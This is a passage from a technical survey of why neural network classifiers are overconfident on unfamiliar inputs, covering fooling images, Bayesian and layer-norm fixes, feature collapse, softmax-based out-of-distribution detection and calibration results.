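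Networks can also have high confidence on meaningless images whose pixel values are all valid. Hein and colleagues changed every out-of-range pixel in their scaled noise images to the nearest valid value. For each of the four training datasets, the ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. These images are odd, though, since at the median scaling factor for MNIST, about a third of the pixels become completely white.

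Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already found such images. They started with random pixels, changed some of them at random, and kept any change that raised a network's confidence that the image was a particular digit. The network used ReLUs and had an error rate of 0.94% on real digits. After fewer than 50 rounds, they had an image for every digit from 0 to 9 that looked like static to a person but that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

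Nguyen and colleagues also tried a search that produces regular patterns. Images classified as a 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. They concluded that an image needs only the features that distinguish a digit from the others to be classified as that digit.

A larger training set helped somewhat. On a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the static-like images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes still had an image with at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Retraining the MNIST network with an extra class for fooling images didn't solve the problem, because a new search still produced images that fooled it, even after the network had been retrained many times.

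These experiments show that classifiers are unjustifiably confident in large regions of the space of valid images. Because the researchers searched for the worst cases, their results don't show that an ordinary new image is likely to fall in one of these regions. An attacker can run the same search, but the next task in a sequence of digit tasks isn't chosen by searching for images that fool the classifier.

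Other kinds of data have no such limits. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) studied networks that predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a date. The scan stays within its usual range, but the date can be any distance from the training period. They proved that confidence still tends to 1 when only some of the inputs grow. The fixed inputs add a constant to each first-layer sum, so the network behaves like a smaller one that receives only the growing inputs.

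The effect appeared within a few years of the training period. In a simulation with ten disease scores, accuracy fell from 78% inside the training period to 14% outside it, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points. A network trained on real patient data from 2005 to 2008 had a gap of 52 points on data from 2016 to 2022.

### Guarantees for far-away inputs

Later work changed the network so that the theorem no longer applies. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single value of each last-layer weight with a bell curve of plausible values and averaged the predictions over them. For two classes, the resulting confidence is approximately

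$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the gap between the logits and $v$ is its variance. Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to the distance, but so does the square root of $v$, and the fraction settles at a constant.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the slope of 2 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, and the offset of −1 is known. Confidence is now about 65% at $x = 1$ and 80% at $x = 4$, and it levels off at 83%. Far out, almost every plausible slope gives near-certainty, but about one in six is negative and favours the other class, so the average can't reach 100%. Far-away inputs still get higher confidence than the training examples here, because the guarantee only sets an upper limit.

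In practice the method often did better than that. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks on the two MNIST digits that were hardest to tell apart and tested them on noise scaled up by a factor of 100. The ordinary network had 100% confidence on the noise, and its AUROC was 0.2%, which means the noise almost always got higher confidence than the digits. With the Bayesian last layer, confidence on the noise was 67.5% and the AUROC was 99.6%, but mean confidence on real digits also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4%.

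Their proof covers only two classes, and the results with ten were mixed. On noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, the Bayesian last layer cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but left the MNIST network's at 99.9%. Treating the weights of all layers as uncertain lowered the MNIST network's confidence to 55.6%. A Bayesian last layer also helped partially in Hoffmann and Klein's work, reducing the 52-point gap for real patients to 38 points.

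In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) remove the ceiling problem in theory. They add the equivalent of infinitely many ReLU units, placed at ever greater distances from the data. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so its square root outgrows the mean gap and the probabilities become equal. The proof holds for any number of classes, and the extension works on an already trained Bayesian network.

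Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, keep a single set of weights and add an output for "none of these". Its logit is

$$z_{\text{none}} = w \cdot h^2 + b$$

where $h^2$ is the list of squared features and all the weights in $w$ are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so the squares eventually overtake them. Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class wins far from the data in almost every direction.

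They trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted images and tested it on noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000. Ordinary networks had an FPR95 of at least 99.4%, while networks with both the extra class and the squares had 0%. Without the squares, the extra class was unreliable, and its average FPR95 ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the training collection.

However, the squares made little difference on realistic images. For a network trained on clothing, the average FPR95 was 70.6% with ordinary training, 2.2% with the plain extra class and 2.3% with the squared one. Most of the improvement must have come from training on unfamiliar images.

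The two problems differ even more clearly in another of their comparisons. A model that estimates how common each combination of features is also had an FPR95 of 0% on the far-away noise, but on realistic images it raised the MNIST network's FPR95 from 10.9% to 47.7%. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how cells respond to changes, restates a theorem about far-away inputs, under which the estimated evidence falls to zero as an input is scaled up.

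Layer normalisation, which some networks already use, limits confidence far from the training data. It rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, separately for each input, so making the input ten times larger barely changes what the later layers receive. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits then stay within limits. Batch normalisation does not limit them this way, because it takes its scale from the training data.

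Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. If the network has at least one layer normalisation, its expected output stays within a fixed limit for all inputs. If it has none, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. Confidence can still be high when the output is limited, because with two classes a gap of 7 between the logits gives 99.9% confidence.

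## How unfamiliar inputs come to look familiar inside the network

A 7 shown to a network trained on 0s and 1s isn't far enough from the training data for the ReLU theorem to apply, so the network's confidence depends on the features its hidden layers compute for the image. Pearce and colleagues studied how such features lead to high or low confidence. They wanted to explain why softmax confidence typically detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, even though researchers often say it can't capture epistemic uncertainty. Methods designed to capture this uncertainty usually add only one to five points.

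### Length and angle

Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the features. We can picture the features $h$ and the class's weights $w_i$ as two arrows. If we leave out the constant offset, the logit is

$$z_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is an arrow's length and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The length of $h$ measures how strongly the features respond overall, and the cosine measures how well their combination matches the class's weights.

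Halving the length of $h$ halves every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. A shorter $h$ therefore lowers the largest probability.

A worse match usually lowers confidence too, but not always. Pearce and colleagues constructed a counterexample with three classes whose weights have length 1 and point up, left and right. Features of length 1 that point right get a confidence of 66.5%. Turning them about 26 degrees downwards makes them match "right" less well, but confidence rises to 70.0% because the logit for "up" falls more than the logit for "right".

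### Evenly spaced classes

Pearce and colleagues prove that, with two or three classes, a worse match always lowers confidence if the weight vectors have equal lengths and evenly spaced directions. They give an approximate argument that the same holds for large numbers of classes.

Evenly spaced weights cancel out when we add them up. For $K$ classes with weights of length 1, the squared length of the sum is $K + K(K-1)\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between any two classes. Setting this to zero gives

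$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

so two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart.

Cross-entropy training favours this arrangement. Pearce and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions such as equally common classes, that the loss with a penalty on large weights is lowest when the classes are evenly spaced and each class's features cluster tightly around their own direction. The trained networks they examined came reasonably close. The offsets were small, the weights had similar lengths, and the angles were nearly even, although related classes such as dog breeds pointed in somewhat similar directions.

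One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights affects detection. LeNet, a small convolutional network, was trained on three MNIST digits, with these weights either fixed in various arrangements or adjusted by training. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. Accuracy on digits was around 99.5% for every arrangement, but AUROC for detecting the clothing images was high only when the weights were evenly spaced or adjusted by training. Even spacing leaves more room near the decision boundaries, where unfamiliar features get low confidence.

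### Weak responses to unfamiliar images

This room helps only if the feature vectors of unfamiliar images fall in it. Pearce and colleagues argue that they often do, because training makes the hidden layers respond mainly to whatever distinguishes the trained classes. For example, a unit that responds to the loop of a 9 responds weakly to most pictures of trousers. If a few such units do respond, the combination is rarely one that the training digits produced. The feature vectors of unfamiliar images therefore tend to be shorter and to match every class less well. The researchers measured both effects in larger networks.

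They also ran a brute-force test, training a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and showing it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable parts of digits. This fits with the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues found.

Depth seems to strengthen the filter. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, accuracy soon levelled off but AUROC kept improving. The usual split-MNIST network has only two hidden layers and no convolutions, so it may filter less strongly than the networks in their main experiments.

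### A calculation for ten classes

Pearce and colleagues combine length and angle in a simplified formula for the largest probability:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the best-matching class. The formula assumes evenly spaced classes and a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ with every other class. The lengths and cosines below are invented for illustration and use $K = 10$.

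| Image | Length | Cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, familiar digit | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| Unrelated picture | 3 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Unseen digit that shares strokes with a familiar one | 8 | 0.8 | 0.994 |

For the clear digit, the exponent is −10 × (0.111 + 0.9), or about −10.1. The exponential is about 0.00004, and nine times that is 0.0004, which leaves a confidence of 0.9996.

The unrelated picture is easy to flag. The network's prediction is slightly less confident for the unseen digit than for the clear one, but a familiar digit in messy handwriting could easily have the same length and cosine as the unseen digit.

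Pearce and colleagues mean the formula to rank images, not to give exact probabilities. With evenly spaced classes, the ten cosines must add up to zero, so if the largest is 0.5, the other nine can't all be −1/9. Without the shortcut of setting them all to −1/9, the unrelated picture's confidence is at most 37%.

The ranking depends only on the length multiplied by the sum of the cosine and 1/9, so a strong response (a large length) can make up for a poor match (a low cosine). Features with a length of 20 and a cosine of only 0.5 get a higher confidence than the clear digit.

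Split-MNIST has two classes per task, which makes low confidence less likely. With weights of length 1 that point in opposite directions, the gap between the logits is $2\lVert h \rVert\cos\theta$. The unrelated picture, with $\lVert h \rVert = 3$ and $\cos\theta = 0.5$, now gets a confidence of 95%, because there is one other class instead of nine.

### How the mechanism fails

Pearce and colleagues list several reasons why an unfamiliar image can still get high confidence.

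Saturation is a rounding problem. In the single-precision arithmetic that networks commonly use, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Images with gaps of 20 and 30 therefore get the same probability, whereas exact arithmetic would keep them in order. Dividing the logits by 10 before applying softmax gives 88% and 95%, which restores the order. Two easily separated digits could produce gaps this large, so saturation may affect some split-MNIST results.

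In extrapolation, unfamiliar features land farther from the decision boundary than the training features do. The ReLU theorem describes an extreme case, but a moderately strong response away from the boundary is enough to make the classifier confident.

Ambiguous training images also make unfamiliar images harder to detect. If many training images are ambiguous, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images must accept some with low confidence, so it also accepts unfamiliar images with similar confidence.

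Feature overlap occurs when a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce nearly the same final-layer activations, so no score computed from those activations can distinguish them. For example, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, and then showed it digits. The digits consistently produced the features of ankle boots, and the network classified them as boots with high confidence.

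### How much each cause contributes

Pearce and colleagues compared these causes by training ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, separately on each of five datasets. They tested each trained network on the other four datasets and averaged the results over five runs.

They scored every image in several ways, including the entropy of the softmax output and the same entropy after dividing the logits by 10. Another score, feature density, did not use the softmax. To compute it, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and measured how improbable a new image's features were under it.

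Dividing the logits changed nothing, so they attributed no errors to saturation. Using feature density raised the mean AUROC from 88.4% to 92.6%. They attributed this 4.2-point gain to extrapolation and ambiguity together, because density can flag features that are far from both the boundary and the training data, and it doesn't penalise ambiguous digits whose features are common in training. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, the shortfall from 100%, to feature overlap.

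| Trained on | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, feature density | Extrapolation and ambiguity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The original table lists an overlap of 0.7 for CIFAR-10. This must be a misprint for 10.7, which is 100 minus 89.3 and the only value that produces the mean of 7.4. The caption also calls saturation the dominant cause in these networks, although every entry for saturation is zero.

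Pearce and colleagues conclude that overlap does more harm than extrapolation, contrary to the usual view. This is true on average and for the three colour datasets, but extrapolation did more harm in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. Their overlap was tiny, probably because house numbers and photographs of trucks have little in common with digits or clothing.

The subtraction also requires an accurate density estimate. If the fitted clouds describe the training features badly, the resulting errors count as overlap even when the features differ. The researchers tuned the clouds extensively to get the best AUROC, which makes the estimate of overlap more believable but gives density an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, where the unfamiliar images aren't available for tuning. Even a perfect density estimate isn't always the best detector, as the earlier example with two bell curves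 showed. So 7.4 points is a rough estimate and probably includes errors that a better score could avoid.

### Digits with more than one right answer

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when ambiguity is common in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They used a network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images, and mixed the codes of two digits to produce images between the two. They gave each image several labels, sampled from the probabilities of a group of ordinary MNIST classifiers. They combined 60,000 of these training images with the 60,000 original ones and called the result Dirty-MNIST.

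They then trained three networks on it and tested them against Fashion-MNIST. One used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs.

| Network | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Pearce and colleagues measured about 94% for softmax confidence on ordinary MNIST against the same clothing images. The networks differ, but the drop of about ten points suggests that ambiguous digits make softmax confidence considerably worse at distinguishing digits from clothing. In the ResNet, the features separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, but the softmax output lost most of that separation.

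The LeNet result is hard to interpret with the subtraction method. Switching from entropy to density lowered LeNet's AUROC by 13 points, so the contribution of extrapolation and ambiguity would come out as minus 13 points. Density improves on entropy only if the features separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones and the fitted density captures that separation.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can also waste labelling effort. In another experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues used a network's uncertainty to choose which images people should label next, from a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Accuracy peaked at about 50% when they measured uncertainty with softmax entropy, but reached 70% after 240 labelled images when they used feature density.

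Mukhoti and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust the entropy of a single network. Suppose we average the outputs of several separately trained networks. The entropy of the average equals the networks' mean entropy plus a term for how much they disagree. Say a shoe and an ambiguous digit both have a total entropy of 0.6, with 0.4 from disagreement for the shoe but only 0.1 for the digit. The networks' mean entropy is then 0.2 for the shoe and 0.5 for the digit, so at least one network must have lower entropy on the shoe than on the digit. Judged by that network's entropy alone, the shoe would wrongly seem more familiar than the digit.

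Pearce and colleagues accept that individual networks vary in this way, but they expect the average entropy of single networks to rise on unfamiliar images. They also point out that most benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, which practitioners can check from accuracy. I find this reply convincing for ordinary MNIST, where their network reached 99.6% accuracy. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to explain much of the problem in split-MNIST, and overlap is the greater concern.

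### Why training removes useful differences

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call the mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features "feature collapse". They explain it with a small example. An input consists of two measurements, each usually within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on whether the first is positive. The most accurate classifier ignores the second measurement. If it later receives the values 1 and 1,000, its output is the same as for 1 and 0.

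Ignoring a value of 1,000 is a mistake if the second number is a medical test result, but correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet. Nothing in the training labels distinguishes these cases. For a network that learns only 0s and 1s, the bar across the top of a 7 is like the second number, because the network can classify every training image without it.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects this problem with neural collapse, the tendency of trained networks to give all images of a class similar or even identical features. It also notes that neural collapse can occur in layers before the last one. Tight, evenly spaced clusters leave more room between them for unfamiliar features, but a network that removes the differences among 1s may also remove the differences between a 1 and an unfamiliar 7.

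One remedy is to require that distances between inputs survive in the features. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with features $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$, the condition is

$$a\,d(x_1, x_2) \le d(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le b\,d(x_1, x_2)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The left side prevents different inputs from sharing the same features. The right side stops small changes in the input from having huge effects. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both properties by combining spectral normalisation with shortcut connections that carry each layer's input forward.

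van Amersfoort and colleagues instead measured the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre, and added a training penalty to keep the output sensitive to changes in the input. For a network trained on clothing and tested on digits, AUROC was 84.3% with an ordinary softmax, 94.8% with distances alone and 95.5% with the penalty as well. Most of the gain on this pair came from the distances.

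The penalty mattered more for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The softmax scored 90.6%, distances alone 86.1%, and distances with the penalty 92.7%. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. The researchers suspect that the greater variety within each CIFAR-10 class makes training more likely to collapse features. They call their explanation of the penalty speculative, since collapse is still mathematically possible with the penalty.

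A distance-based output layer can't recover information that the hidden layers have removed. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates this with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. A softmax network gave confident predictions everywhere except along the decision boundary. An output layer designed to be uncertain away from the data still gave confident predictions there when its features came from a plain network, but not when they came from a distance-preserving network.

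### Whether richer features solve the problem

A network trained on more varied images may keep more of the differences between inputs that training on a narrow task would discard. Pearce and colleagues tested this with EfficientNetB1, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. In separate runs, they trained it further on one of five datasets (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves) and used the other four as unfamiliar images.

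The mean AUROC was 99.5% for entropy and rounded to 100.0% for feature density, so there was almost no error left for overlap to explain. Saturation appeared for the first time, but it lowered AUROC by only 0.3 points. However, the experiment changed the network and the datasets as well as the earlier training, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Some of it may have come from the choice of datasets, since satellite images are easy to distinguish from pictures of cats.

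Pearce and colleagues took the unfamiliar images in both experiments from unrelated datasets, and they warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues tested harder cases. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. A detector that measured distance from the training clusters had an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, in nearly the same range as for real trucks.

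They also measured overlap more directly than the subtraction does. They trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones by their features, then tested it on new examples. A real detector can't train on the unfamiliar images, so they treated this classifier's errors as irreducible. That word is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

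Even clearly different features can be hard to use for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues restricted a distance-based detector to the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, which raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar images will appear. Some of what Pearce and colleagues count as overlap may instead be this difficulty in choosing directions.

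Li and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Larger networks reduced the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only slowly, and even the largest, trained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of more than 5%. This is a better test of varied training than comparing satellite images with pets, and the result is much less encouraging. Some networks improved sharply, but they had already been trained on the broader collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs.

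Softmax confidence did considerably worse than the linear classifier. Its average FPR95 across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images was 66.5%, so about two thirds of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar. A network's confidence on striped textures was indistinguishable from its confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Confidence was low on familiar photographs that showed several objects, and when Li and colleagues compared only these with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC fell to about 60%.

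The problem also occurs with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of 95.6% on sentence pairs based on image captions. But judging those pairs is the same kind of task, so we might prefer the model to answer confidently.

Li and colleagues also criticize several proposed repairs to classifier-based detection. Combining features with logits helped on some datasets but not consistently, because the logits are computed from the same features, including any overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of outside images improved detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten points on familiar classes in altered images. They also object to using uncertainty about the network's weights, because that uncertainty almost disappears with enough familiar data, even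 though unfamiliar images can still appear.

Pearce and colleagues argue instead that softmax confidence partially captures epistemic uncertainty. The two positions can be reconciled, because confidence often falls on images that lack the features of every trained class but often stays high on images that have some of those features.

The case of unseen digits is more like that of the dogs and cats than that of the satellite images, because unseen digits share the format, the kind of strokes and often the writers of the training digits. Training on only two digits also does little to make a network preserve the differences. In the extreme case, it could separate 0s from 1s by checking for ink in the centre of the image, and an 8, whose loops cross there, would then have the same features as a 1. Real networks preserve more information than this, but the task does not require them to preserve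 enough to distinguish an 8 from the training digits.

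## How well softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images in practice

Researchers have evaluated softmax confidence by measuring whether the probabilities match the network's accuracy and whether unfamiliar images get lower confidence than familiar ones. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

Two hypothetical classifiers each tell 0s from 1s with 80% accuracy. Classifier A has 80% confidence on every image, digit or shoe. Its confidence matches its accuracy on digits but can't distinguish digits from shoes, so the AUROC is 50%. Classifier B has 99% confidence on every digit and 98% on every shoe. It overstates its accuracy on digits by 19 percentage points, but a threshold of 98.5% separates digits from shoes perfectly.

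### Matching probabilities to accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how far networks were from this. They sorted test images into 15 bins by confidence and compared each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. The weighted average of the differences is the expected calibration error (ECE):

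$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. Suppose 60 of 100 images fall in a bin with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 40 in a bin with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues found that larger networks were more accurate but often worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. They link this to cross-entropy loss, which continues to reward higher confidence. In one training run, error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy loss on those images rose.

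They corrected this with temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that minimised the loss on familiar images held back from training. Adjusting this one number removed most of the error.

| Network and data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (5 layers), CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet (110 layers), CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet (110 layers), CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ResNet (152 layers), ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |

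Temperature scaling helps much less with detection. Classifier B needs a temperature of about 3.3 to bring its confidence on digits down from 99% to 80%, where it is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence on shoes then falls from 98% to 76%, but its answers about shoes are never right, and the ranking hasn't changed.

Changing the softmax temperature can't stop a two-class network from being overconfident on new classes. Its accuracy on those classes is zero, but the larger of its two probabilities is always at least 50%, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 50 points.

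### When familiar classes look different

Tilted or blurred images of familiar classes still have a correct answer, so confidence could in principle fall along with accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by rotating MNIST digits or shifting them sideways by increasing amounts.

Accuracy on the altered digits fell for every method tested. Temperature scaling, fitted to ordinary digits, didn't keep the probabilities accurate on the altered ones, and nearly every method except the unscaled softmax did better. Most methods also gave high-confidence answers to images from notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces.

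*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) reanalyses the same predictions. For each rotated digit, it lists the most probable answers until their probabilities add up to 95%. At a rotation of 15 degrees, the lists from all seven methods included the correct digit at least 95% of the time. The lists included the correct digit less often as the rotation increased, but more often again after about 120 degrees, probably because a 0, 1 or 8 looks much the same upside down.

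Only one method produced lists that grew steadily longer as the digits turned, so that their length could have served as a warning. That method replaces each fixed weight with a distribution of plausible values. For a conventional network, the length of the list tracked the rotation less closely.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the ECE across the resulting 80 versions of each test set.

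| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary softmax | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary softmax | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |

Scaling helped here, but the error was still at least 18 points in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests. Confidence can fall and still be far too high if accuracy falls faster, so a large error doesn't mean that confidence failed to react at all.

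### Newer networks

Calibration has not consistently worsened as networks have improved, although Guo and colleagues' results suggested it would. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers. Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, were accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration deteriorated more slowly on distorted images than that of most other model families. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) also reports a lower calibration error for a Vision Transformer than for a ResNet when image brightness changes, although neither model is consistently better on a second measure in the paper.

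The evidence on pretraining is mixed. Minderer and colleagues pretrained networks of the same design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including reading mammograms and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and altered data. The two results are compatible, since large-scale pretraining could help even if adding more pretraining data does not.

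*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some recent networks have too little confidence on familiar images. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, mostly from underconfidence. An older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%.

Hekler and colleagues then used ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. The ECE of the three recent networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, and that of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. A simple explanation is that the change of data lowered accuracy relative to confidence in both groups, which cancelled out some of the recent networks' initial underconfidence. Their lower ECE therefore does not necessarily mean that they had become better at recognising unfamiliar data.

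Temperature scaling removes that safety margin. It increased the ECE of EVA, another of the recent networks, by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the highest.

### Ranking unfamiliar images below familiar ones

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the ranking for an MNIST network that classified 98.3% of test digits correctly.

| Images shown | AUROC | Mean confidence |
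|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) | 96% | 86% |
| notMNIST (typeface letters) | 85% | 92% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs | 95% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |

Taken literally, the probabilities imply that the network would get 86% of the Omniglot characters right, but it can't get any of them right. Ranking images by confidence still works because confidence on real digits is usually even higher. It averaged 99.1% in the similar MNIST network that Hein and colleagues tested.

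The softmax makes the difference between the network's responses look smaller than it is. With two classes, a confidence of 99.9% corresponds to a gap of 6.9 between the logits, and 98% to a gap of 3.9, so a large change in the logits shows up as a change of about two percentage points in confidence.

The threshold therefore has to be based on the network's confidence on familiar images. Rejecting only answers below 50% would mean accepting at least about 70% of the Omniglot characters, since their mean confidence could not otherwise be as high as 86%.

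Confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers on real digits, with an AUROC of 97%. But the network's mean confidence was 86% both on the digits it misclassified and on Omniglot characters, so confidence couldn't distinguish between the two.

### What a threshold accepts

Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, tried a different score based on the softmax output. For each digit, they averaged a small convolutional network's ten output probabilities over the training images of that digit that it classified correctly. They then measured the distance between a new image's output and the average for its predicted digit, and rejected the image if the distance was too large.

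This score is closely related to confidence. If a class average is close to 100% on its own digit, and an output has all its remaining probability on one other digit, the distance is about

$$d \approx \sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_{\max})$$

so a distance of 0.05 corresponds to a confidence of about 96%. The score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other digits, but this changes the distance by at most about a quarter. We should therefore expect it to have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the largest probability.

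The table shows the percentage of images accepted at three thresholds.

| Images | Distance below 0.2 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.1% | 93.9% | 91.8% |
| Handwritten digits from another collection | 81.6% | 72.4% | 67.8% |
| Handwritten letters | 58.0% | 47.0% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in MNIST format | 16.5% | 6.9% | 3.0% |

The threshold that accepts 95% of the MNIST digits is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the FPR95 is between 47% and 58% for letters but only between 7% and 17% for photographs. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the table uses the MNIST digits that the network trained on. The threshold would also reject roughly a fifth to a quarter of the digits from the other collection, even though they belong to the trained classes.

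The score was better at catching mistakes on familiar images. Tightening the threshold from 0.8 to 0.05 raised the number of correct answers per error from 64 to 632 on MNIST, but it also rejected about 8% of the digits. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 197 to 536, with about 2% of the images rejected. Sikar and colleagues tested unfamiliar images only on the MNIST network, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show whether the score can detect new classes.

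### Why similar classes are harder

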